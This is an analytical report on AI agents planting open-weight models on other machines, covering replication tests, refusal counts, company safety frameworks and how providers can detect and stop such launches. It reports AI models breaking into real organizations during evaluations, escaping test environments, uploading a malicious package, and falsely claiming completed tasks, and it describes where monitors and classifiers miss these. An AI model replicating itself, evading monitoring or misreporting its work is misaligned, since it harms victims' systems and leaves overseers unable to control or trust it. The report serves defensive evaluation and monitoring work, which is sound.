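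The dollar figures don't apply to launches, because a planted model doesn't have to destroy data. The survey also predates Claude Mythos. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Respondents were therefore judging policies for an ability that most of them expected to be years away. Their preference for some delay or control, rather than immediate open release, probably does apply to launches, since both policies keep a capable model out of attackers' hands for a while.

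### Whether to restrict open-weight release

Governments or developers could also widen the gap by holding back open weights. In August, Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is much shorter than the four months that GovAI's respondents already doubted. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had shipped them. These exploits need a user to click, but they show how an open-weight model can attack software before users receive the patch.

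The main argument for restriction is that a release is permanent. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. In The Next Web's account of the dispute, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

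Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. Organizations can run these models without sending data to anyone, adapt them to their own systems and rely on them not to change. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defense during the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos considers this overstated.

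Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on the Guan worm, also rejects restriction. Papernot accepts that attackers can build self-replicating agents from open-weight models, but wants researchers to have more access to advanced AI to understand the risk and build defenses. The worm study supports this view, because the researchers needed a model they could run on an isolated network. This is a better argument against a ban than against a delay, because a developer can give researchers the weights before making them public. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, because a list like the one in GovAI's survey would favor large software companies over a hospital or a small open-source project.

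Restricting open-weight releases also can't undo past ones. Qwen3.6-27B is already public, so a new rule could keep agents from planting better models in the future, but they could still launch today's. A rule in one country would do little, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models.

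A general ban therefore looks hard to justify as a defense against launches, since it would take useful tools from defenders and leave attackers with the models they already have. Delaying a particular model is easier to justify if tests show that it could sustain its own spread on common hardware when earlier open-weight models could not. The delay would have to last long enough for defenders to patch the flaws the model can exploit, which probably means months.

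## Scoring a launch in a propagation evaluation

A decision to delay an open-weight model, or to put tighter limits on a closed one, depends partly on test scores. But existing tests differ on whether a launch counts as replication.

### How existing tests treat a launch

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, is among the most detailed public tests of replication. The institute started with an agent that copies itself across the internet and worked backwards to everything such an agent would need. The test's twenty families of tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, such as money or a cloud account; obtaining model weights; installing a model and an agent program on new machines; and keeping access to those machines while avoiding human control.

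Obtaining weights and installing them are separate tasks. In the first, the agent copies model weights to another server despite defenses of varying strength, such as encryption. In the second, called Recursive Replication, it installs and runs weights and an agent script on a network of machines, and the testers check whether the copy can do the same.

The best of the seven models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on their hardest versions. This score, pass@10, is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts can score 50%. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites. They failed the identity checks completely, and struggled to get past realistic defenses around model weights and to set up agents that would keep running. These results are now mainly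 of historical interest. Air and colleagues cite later figures from the institute showing that measured replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

A closed model that plants an open-weight one would earn credit on RepliBench for the installation, but the launch as a whole would get no score. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, and that a developer can cite this as evidence of safety. The argument doesn't hold for launches, because a launcher can download open weights instead of stealing them. Suppose a closed model had a 1% chance of getting its own weights out and an 80% chance of success in each of the other three areas. If the areas were independent, its chance of replicating itself would be about 0.5%, but its chance of carrying out a launch would be about 51%.

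Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, define self-replication more strictly, requiring an agent to copy its own weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines without supervision. But their scoring doesn't check for this. Their latest experiment is the removal job that Zhang and colleagues also reported, in which an agent keeps its service available while an outside process removes copies of it. The agent reaches the last of four milestones by creating a separate deployment that the process leaves alone. In a published example, the agent did this by reusing a ready-made software image with "api-mode" in its name, which suggests that the new copy still called its model over a network and that no weights moved.

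So Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70% on that milestone probably measures provider-dependent copies. The scores are also old, since the newest models in the replication table date from May 2025. The same work covers GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only in other tests.

| Test | What counts as success | A closed model that plants an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Separate tasks in four areas | Gets credit for installing, but no score for the launch |
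| Liu and colleagues, definition | Copying the agent's own weights, code and runtime | Fails |
| Liu and colleagues, milestones | Creating a separate deployment | Could pass, as could a provider-dependent copy |
| Pan and colleagues | Copying the agent's own weights and harness | Goes unmeasured, because the study left out closed models |
| Air and colleagues | Getting an answer from the model installed on the target | Passes |

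### Two ways to get the score wrong

Counting a launch as self-replication overstates what has escaped. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time in the Palisade tests, but the model left running on other people's machines would be Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time on the same task. A company that thought its frontier model could copy itself would also spend more on weight security, but most of those controls do nothing against a launch.

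The opposite mistake is to score a launch as zero because no closed weights were copied. By that rule, all six closed models in the Palisade tests would score zero, and the scores would not show the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. A developer might cite its zero as evidence that its model is safe, although each of Opus 4.6's 29 successful runs ended with a working Qwen model that Anthropic could not have switched off by closing an account.

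### A proposal for four separate results

The scheme below is a new proposal that no evaluator has adopted. It gives four results for each pairing of a launcher with a payload and does not combine them into one score.

One result records whether the launcher got its own weights running on a machine outside its developer's control. Outside evaluators usually can't test this for a closed model because they don't have the weights. They should then leave the entry blank, since a zero would suggest that the agent had tried and failed. The developer can fill it in by placing dummy weights behind its real defenses and asking an agent to get them out.

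The criteria for a working planted model are stricter than Palisade's. The installed model must answer, its harness must be running, and it must have started a task. The evaluator then cuts the launcher off from its provider, waits an hour and checks that the planted model can still finish a small job. A copy that depends on the provider would fail this check, so the evaluator should count such copies separately. The evaluator also needs to inspect the machine directly, because UK AISI found that models sometimes claimed to have completed a task without taking any action.

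To measure unaided reproduction, the evaluator keeps the launcher cut off and gives each planted model a fixed number of attempts on fresh targets. The result is the success rate per attempt, which an assessor needs to estimate the reproduction number. These successes are mostly due to the open-weight model. To find the launcher's contribution, the evaluator can run the same test on copies that the open-weight model set up by itself. If the launcher's planted models do better, the launcher probably left them a better harness or clearer instructions.

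The last result is how much of the launcher's skill and instructions the planted model retains. To measure skill, the evaluator gives both models the same tasks in the same harness and reports the planted model's score as a share of the launcher's. To measure how well the instructions carried over, the evaluator compares the text the planted model holds with what the launcher wrote, then tests whether the model acts on it. The test should include any limits, such as a stop date. An exact copy of the text is not enough because the model may refuse to act on it, as Qwen3.5-122B did in most of its third-hop runs.

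### Palisade's counts under this scheme

Grouping the results by launcher and payload shows which comparisons are fair. The table shows runs in which the installed model answered and excludes refusals. The baseline in each column is the open-weight model installing itself without help from a closed model.

| Launcher | Payload: Qwen3.5-122B | Payload: Qwen3.6-27B | Payload: launcher's own closed weights |
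|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | No test | No test |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | No test | No test |
| Qwen3.5-122B, unaided | 9 of 47 (19%), baseline | No test | Does not apply |
| Qwen3.6-27B, unaided | No test | 16 of 48 (33%), baseline | Does not apply |

With the same payload, Opus 4.6 beat the baseline by 61 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 41 to 74), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gap may come from differences in setup, and running Qwen in Opus 4.6's harness would show how much.

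GPT-5.4 beat the same baseline by 14 points, but the interval runs from about 5 points below the baseline to 33 above, so GPT-5.4 may have been no better at this task than the open-weight model it was installing. A fair comparison with Qwen3.6-27B would require runs in which GPT-5.4 installs that model.

Most of the other results for Opus 4.6 would be blank. Nobody tested whether it could get its own weights out, or whether the models it planted could reproduce. The closest figure for reproduction comes from copies that Qwen3.5-122B had made of itself, which succeeded in 10 of 114 runs. At most 29 of Opus 4.6's 36 runs produced a working planted model, because a run could count as a success without leaving a harness or a task. On skill, the planted model's success rate is 19%, compared with 81% for its launcher.

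### Whether to count refusals

Leaving out refusals makes a large difference for some models, as the full counts from Air and colleagues show.

| Launcher | All runs | Refusals | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 (14%) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 0% | 0% |
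| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 (33%) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 (56%) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 (62%) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 (19%) | 33% | 27% |

Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 40 runs overall, GPT-5.4 in 12 of 82, and Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 124. Refusals barely affect Opus 4.6's lead, but they change other comparisons. GPT-5.4 did twice as well as Opus 4.5 in the runs it accepted, but about the same over all runs. GPT-5.4 also falls well behind Qwen3.6-27B when refusals are included.

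The rate that excludes refused runs is the right measure of what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. It is also right for open-weight models, because anyone can train the refusals out of them. The rate over all runs applies to someone who makes one request to the model as sold and gives up if it refuses. Few attackers would give up so easily, since a refused request is easy to reword and repeat. For a persistent attacker, the rate that excludes refused runs is probably more accurate.

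The rate over all runs depends on the mix of instructions, so an evaluator could lower it by using more wordings that the model tends to refuse. Publishing refusals separately for each wording would reveal this. The rate without refusals is accurate only if the evaluator can recognize refusals. UK AISI saw models quietly skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. If some of GPT-5's 47 failures were refusals of this kind, its score of zero understates its ability.

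### How many runs a score needs

Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%. That interval accounts only for random variation across repeated runs against the same target, so the success rate could be far lower against a well-defended machine.

A score of zero needs even more careful interpretation. GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a success. No model in the Palisade tests had that many first-hop runs.

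Allowing ten attempts, as RepliBench does, makes low success rates easier to detect but hides differences between strong models. On that measure, Opus 4.6 would score almost 100% and Qwen3.5-122B about 88%, so the gap between them would shrink from 61 points to 12. Ten attempts is a fair allowance for someone renting machines, who can start again after each failure. For break-ins, where each failure has worse consequences, the success rate per attempt is more useful.

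### How company policies came to downgrade replication

Anthropic and OpenAI both once treated autonomous replication as an ability that could call for stronger safeguards. Both have since downgraded it.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the original policy of September 2023 made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for increased safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not require its ASL-3 standard, the next tier of protections. According to Air and colleagues, version 3.0 of February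 2026 dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective July 8, 2026, has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for replication or hacking. A launch by one of Anthropic's internal agents could fall under the misalignment threshold only if it amounted to sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. A launch ordered by a customer would not fall under any of the thresholds. Anthropic could still discuss launches in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, since the thresholds are only the minimum those reports must cover.

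OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation among its new research categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says these areas could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that the company is still developing threat models and tests for them. Air and colleagues point out that because the ability is no longer in a tracked category, it no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

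OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Launches now meet some of these criteria fairly clearly. The Palisade tests show that they are plausible and measurable, and they are irreversible because a developer can't recall a planted model. The case is weaker on severity and novelty. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a few Qwen models on rented servers would fall far short of that. A launch is also hard to call novel when open-weight models can already copy themselves, if less reliably. The case for tracking launches would be much stronger if planted models proved able to sustain their own spread.

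thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the downgrade at the time, citing RepliBench as evidence that models were already close to autonomous replication. The post also rejects the idea that replication matters only when OpenAI can point to a particular harm that would follow, because a company that defends only against threats it can describe in detail will miss others. The July intrusion into Hugging Face gives this argument some support. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports. Not every critic of the new framework opposed this part of it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that faults OpenAI's security plans, says that adding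 the research categories "seems good".

Criticism of Anthropic's version 3.0 has been more general. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the risk reports but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Whether other thresholds would catch a launch

OpenAI still tracks hacking ability, which covers part of a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the framework's critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A threshold based on well-protected systems would miss many launches, since a launcher can pick an easy target or rent a machine.

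In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI also promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The announcement does not mention autonomous replication. But OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model whose general capability at least matches Sol's, whatever it scores on any particular risk. This rule would apply to such a model if it attempted a launch during testing, even if nobody had ever tested it for replication.

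Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Its 2025 versions dropped that level. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical level definitions to focus on the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. A level of this kind could suit launches, if the company chose to define one.

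The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, includes self-replication among the abilities that companies should consider when they assess systemic risks, and treats loss of control as one of those risks. But it lets each company define its own risk levels, so there is no common score at which a company must act. Launches also don't fit well with the code's idea of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. After a launch, the developer can still do all of this with its closed model, but it can't shut down the open-weight model that its agent launched, which another company released.

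### What each result should trigger

Under the proposed scheme, a developer would respond to each result with measures that can affect it. If an agent exfiltrates its own weights, its developer should strengthen weight security and restrict that agent's access before using it further. If an agent can plant a working model, its developer should screen for customer requests to launch models and limit which machines its own agents can contact.

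A closed model's developer should have to take these steps when the model clearly does better than the open-weight baseline with the same payload. Restricting a closed model that is no better than an open-weight one would mostly inconvenience legitimate customers. Under this rule, Opus 4.6 would have triggered the steps in February 2026, while settling the question for GPT-5.4 would have taken more runs. The comparison would fit Anthropic's existing policy, which requires the company to explain how its models compare with competitors' if it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. When that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

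The closed model's developer has little control over unaided reproduction, so other people need to act on it. An evaluator should report a high rate to the open-weight model's developer, ideally before release, and to the people who secure likely targets. With five attempts per model, a population grows when more than 20% of attempts succeed. Since the number of suitable targets is unknown, it would be safer to act somewhat below that rate. Action is more urgent if tests show that a planted model keeps most of its launcher's skill, which makes it more dangerous, or ignores an order to stop, which makes it harder to contain.

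Evaluators would need to remeasure the baseline whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. If the next Qwen model succeeded in 80% of runs, Opus 4.6 would no longer have a meaningful lead, and its developer would no longer have to take special measures. But launches would be more dangerous, because the planted models would be much better at spreading. A high baseline should therefore trigger action even when no closed model exceeds it, starting with securing the machines that planted models could use.

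## Monitoring for a launch from the provider's side

Securing the machines that planted models could use takes months, but one well-timed intervention can stop a particular launch. The closed model's provider is usually in the best position to intervene because the launcher's commands and their output all pass through its servers.

### What the provider can see at each stage

| Stage | What reaches the provider | What the provider can do |
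|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | The account's age, payment details and earlier sessions | Check who the customer is |
| The request | The customer's instructions | Have the model refuse |
| Getting a machine | Commands for breaking in or renting, and their output | Block the next command or end the session |
| Installing the model | Commands that move the weights and start a server, but not the weights | Block the next command or end the session |
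| Passing on the task | The planted model's instructions, if the launcher writes them | End the session and keep the text as evidence |
| The planted model runs alone | Nothing | Warn other people |
| The launcher keeps directing the planted model | Orders and reports | Cut the link |

In the Palisade tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which is roughly how long a provider has to notice a launch and stop it. The most useful part of that time is near the end, when the agent starts moving weights onto a machine it has just broken into. The provider then has evidence of both the break-in and the installation, but the planted model isn't running yet. Transferring Qwen3.5-122B takes 16 minutes on a fast connection, which is plenty of time for software to react but very little for a person who first has to be alerted.

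A real break-in would probably take longer than Palisade's, because its agents were given the address of a machine with an easily exploited flaw. An agent that had to search for a suitable machine would give the provider more time and more evidence. If the agent rented a machine instead, the provider would have less time and less evidence, since customers rent servers and install models on them every day.

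A provider that reviews sessions only overnight would find the launch after the planted model had been running for hours. At one attempt an hour, a planted model could make 24 attempts in a day. With that many suitable targets, it would produce about two more copies at the 8% success rate of Palisade's later hops, or about eight at Qwen3.6-27B's 33% rate.

The provider has much more time if the launcher stays to direct the planted model. Before cutting the link, the provider should save their messages, because the planted model's reports may contain the addresses of other machines. Continuing to watch could reveal more of these machines, but it is hard to justify if the planted models are still copying themselves.

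### Why no single sign is enough

Air and colleagues name four signs of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new inference servers and network scanning. They explain that detection is difficult in practice because their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each machine differently, so a rule that looks for one exact series of commands would miss many launches. Large transfers and new inference servers are also routine at any company that works with machine learning.

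The provider has the same difficulty when it reads a transcript. A customer who asks an agent to install Qwen on a server is almost always doing normal engineering. Breaking into a machine is more suspicious, but security testers do it with the owner's permission, and their commands look much like a criminal's. Programmers also commonly have one agent write instructions for another.

The combination is far less common, and there are few innocent explanations for an agent gaining unauthorized access to a machine, installing a model there and leaving the model with instructions. One is an authorized experiment, and Palisade's runs would have matched the pattern. Researchers who plan such tests should therefore tell the provider in advance.

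If the agent pays honestly for a rented machine, a launch on it lacks the first of these signs, and the provider has to rely mostly on the instructions the agent gives the model. Telling a model to copy itself onto other people's computers is unusual, unlike telling it to answer a company's support questions.

Anthropic's records of real misuse also suggest that combinations matter more than counts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with the hacking techniques the accounts had used. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). The best single marker was lateral movement, going from one machine to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that used AI for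 it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

One group reached the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because it had Claude chain the stages of an attack and decide what to do next, both of which a launcher also has to do. Guru and colleagues write that the standard catalog of hacking techniques has no entry for this behavior, so a detector built only on the catalog would miss it.

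These results support building a launch detector around the sequence of actions instead of a list of suspicious commands. But they don't show how well a provider can separate attackers from ordinary customers, because Anthropic had already banned every account in the study. The scores also depend partly on how Anthropic weighs different techniques.

### Refusals and automated classifiers

A refusal can stop a launch at the earliest point and with the least effort. Its main weakness is that a person can ask again and may get a different answer, as the uneven refusal rates in the Palisade tests suggest. If the provider records refusals, it can spot an account that returns with a milder description of the same job, which deserves a closer look. Refusals are less help when an agent starts a launch unasked, because there is no initial request to turn down.

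Providers also run classifiers, which are separate automated checks that flag prohibited activity in a model's inputs and outputs. Some block a request before the model can act on it. Because many security tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, Anthropic has a verification program that lets approved defenders continue such work. For those customers, signs of a break-in are weaker evidence of misuse, so a provider would have to pay more attention to what the agent installs afterwards.

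Anthropic tested its classifiers on three incidents from 2026 in which Claude models had attacked real companies during security exercises run without these safeguards. The classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would have stopped all three, and each triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, leaving out the instructions, every classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

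That is encouraging for detecting the break-in part of a launch. But none of the three incidents included a planted model, so the tests don't show whether the classifiers would recognize an agent planting one. A launch that begins on a rented machine needs no break-in, so a hacking classifier might find nothing to flag.

Such classifiers also produce many alarms, so Anthropic leaves them off during its own hacking evaluations, even though an unrequested launch is relatively likely in those runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a replacement that Anthropic built in August. The new classifier looks for an agent that aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or that unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before then, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally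 reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Tests in 2026 found gaps in this kind of monitoring, so a provider can't take the absence of an alarm as proof that no launch happened.

### Review across sessions and accounts

Some attacks look harmless until someone examines their steps together. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its software divided the work among many Claude agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses.

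Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The sustained activity of the attack eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests at several operations per second, a rate no human team could have managed by hand.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its full extent. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Some intrusions had already succeeded before the campaign was detected. Anthropic has not published when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown.

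This kind of detection works better against a launcher that makes a hundred attempts than against one that makes a single attempt. A campaign against 30 organizations generates a lot of activity to detect, but one launch might fit into a single one-hour session. A ten-day investigation would also be slow if the planted models were spreading, although the provider could warn each machine's owner as soon as it found the address.

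Searching across accounts could be more useful after a launch than before it. The provider may have the exact instructions the launcher left, and every copy may carry the same text. If a planted model later opens its own account to ask a closed model for help, its requests might contain some of that text. The provider could search new traffic for the text and share it with other providers so they could do the same.

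### Identity checks and stolen accounts

An account's history can make an ambiguous session easier to judge. If a bank's security team has tested the same systems for a year, another break-in there is probably authorized. But if a week-old account does the same thing, the provider has good reason to ask for proof of permission.

But the account's owner isn't always the person using it. Software reaches a closed model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, and criminals steal these keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. In both cases, the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners, so stricter checks on those owners' identities would not have revealed the attackers.

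A sudden change in what an account does is a better sign of a stolen key. If a retailer's customer-service account starts scanning servers, the provider should suspect theft, cancel the key and tell the retailer. It has to act quickly. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours.

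Identity checks don't cover the provider's own agents, which don't need a customer account. For those agents, the provider has to rely on live monitoring and on limits to where they can connect.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider generally doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic makes exceptions where it has to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so a classifier can check such a customer's session as it happens. But if the classifier misses a launch, the provider may have no transcript to search later, even if a victim supplies the exact time and address.

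Many customers reach closed models through another company's cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. The customer's account is then with the cloud company, so the model's developer may need that company's help to find out which customer ran a session. A launcher that used the same model through two clouds could also look like two unrelated customers.

Providers have started to narrow these blind spots for their strongest models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced a retention policy for its Mythos-class models that also applied to organizations with zero data retention, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Some business customers objected. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic offered them a compromise, as The Stack reports. Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor for misuse, but they can keep it in their own cloud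 storage under their own retention rules. OpenAI had announced a similar policy in August.

The compromise leaves some temporary gaps. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages, with broad availability in the fall of 2026. Eligible customers have zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until they receive it. They can also choose fully automated review, which presumably means that no Anthropic employee reads their transcripts. A provider that relies on people to confirm alarms would need another way to confirm them for these customers, such as asking their security teams.

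### Why rare launches produce so many false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Nobody knows how many launches take place, but suppose a provider handles 100 million sessions and 10 of them are launches. If its detector catches 90% of launches and wrongly flags 0.1% of other sessions, it would find 9 of the 10 launches but also flag about 100,000 innocent sessions.

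Now suppose that every flagged session goes through a second check, which is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| | Launches flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 9 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| After two checks | About 8 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |

The second check misses about one more launch but removes nearly all the false alarms. At ten minutes per flagged session, the alarms from the first check would take eight people a year to read, while those left after the second would take about 18 hours in total.

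This improvement depends on the two checks being independent, which is hard to achieve. If both use the same transcript, both may flag an authorized security exercise as an attack. If the second check repeated a tenth of the first check's mistakes instead of a thousandth, about 10,000 false alarms would remain, too many for people to read within the hour. The checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. One could examine the agent's commands, while the other examines the account's history and whether the target machine belongs to the customer.

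The provider also has to decide what to do with a flagged session until the second check is complete. Closing every account that the first check flagged would cut off up to 100,000 innocent customers, while letting the sessions continue would allow some launches to finish. Pausing a flagged session for a few minutes seems better than either, if the second check is automated. A customer legitimately installing a model loses very little from a short pause, but a launch can't continue without the closed model's next command.

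### What happened when Anthropic searched its own records

Two large searches by Anthropic in 2026 show how hard it is to find a few serious cases after the event. The first began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company stopped all its hacking evaluations the day the search began and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems during an exercise that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

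The search was fast, but nobody had looked until another company's incident prompted it. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search also missed a case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They included a fourth incident, undetected since January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems.

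Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs from subagents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The initial scan flagged about 1.9% of transcripts, compared with 0.1% in the illustration above. That was reasonable because the search had no deadline, so Anthropic could read millions of harmless transcripts to miss fewer serious ones. A live monitor has to be much more selective.

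The search missed the January case because it didn't include that transcript, and a better classifier would not have helped. A provider looking for past launches should therefore start with a complete list of the places where its agents run, including exercises hosted by outside partners. It would also have to look for signs that an agent installed a model, since internet access alone doesn't indicate a launch. The wider search is good evidence that the transcripts it covered contain no similar break-in, but it was not designed to find planted models.

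The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scan as forensic work on a scale that almost no other company could match. The scan was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

### Who can find a planted model once it runs alone

After the launcher leaves, the provider has to pass what it knows to people who can see the machine or its traffic. The provider's records may be the only link between the planted model and the launch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that rogue copies of an organization's agent could keep acting after the organization believes it has shut them down, and expects that people could trace the copies' actions back to the organization. A planted model's actions would be harder to trace to the provider, because a different company released the model's weights.

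The machine's owner is best placed to find and remove the model. An owner who keeps a list of approved model servers could notice one that isn't on it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built also left consistent traces on the network. Its copies made regular connections on unusual ports, added their own login keys to machines and reused passwords across machines. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features for hiding, and they warn that a real attacker might not leave these traces.

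Owners can also limit the damage before they detect anything. Guan and colleagues recommend zero-trust security, which checks identity and permission for every access request, even those from inside the network. A model planted on one office computer would then gain much less from being inside. They also suggest that organizations use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and automate patch testing so that patches can be installed sooner.

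The median time to detect an intrusion is ten days, so most owners would be too slow without outside help. A warning from the provider could cut detection time to hours.

A cloud company knows which customer rents each machine and can suspend the machine immediately. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends that cloud companies verify their customers' identities to make it harder for rogue AI systems to acquire computing power. It suggests the same for online financial services and freelance platforms, where an agent might earn or move money. These checks would help most against a launcher that rents its own machines. If the agent has broken into a customer's server, the cloud company sees a verified customer running a model, which is normal. The company could still compare the server's activity with its past activity, or act on a warning from the provider.

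Model libraries such as Hugging Face can see downloads but have little reason to suspect any particular one, because a launcher downloads the same unaltered file as everyone else. Libraries of ordinary software have an easier task because they can scan for harmful code. During one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. A similar scan would find nothing harmful in a copy of Qwen. Model libraries are more useful for tracing a launch than for detecting one. If the provider supplies the address of one affected machine, the library may be able to find other downloads from the same address or account.

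No one has the authority to shut down a whole population of planted models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes this point about rogue replication in general, which it places at the edge of what organizations deploying agents can deal with. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers AI systems confined to data centers fairly simple to shut down, but warns that rogue ones could be very difficult or effectively impossible to track down.

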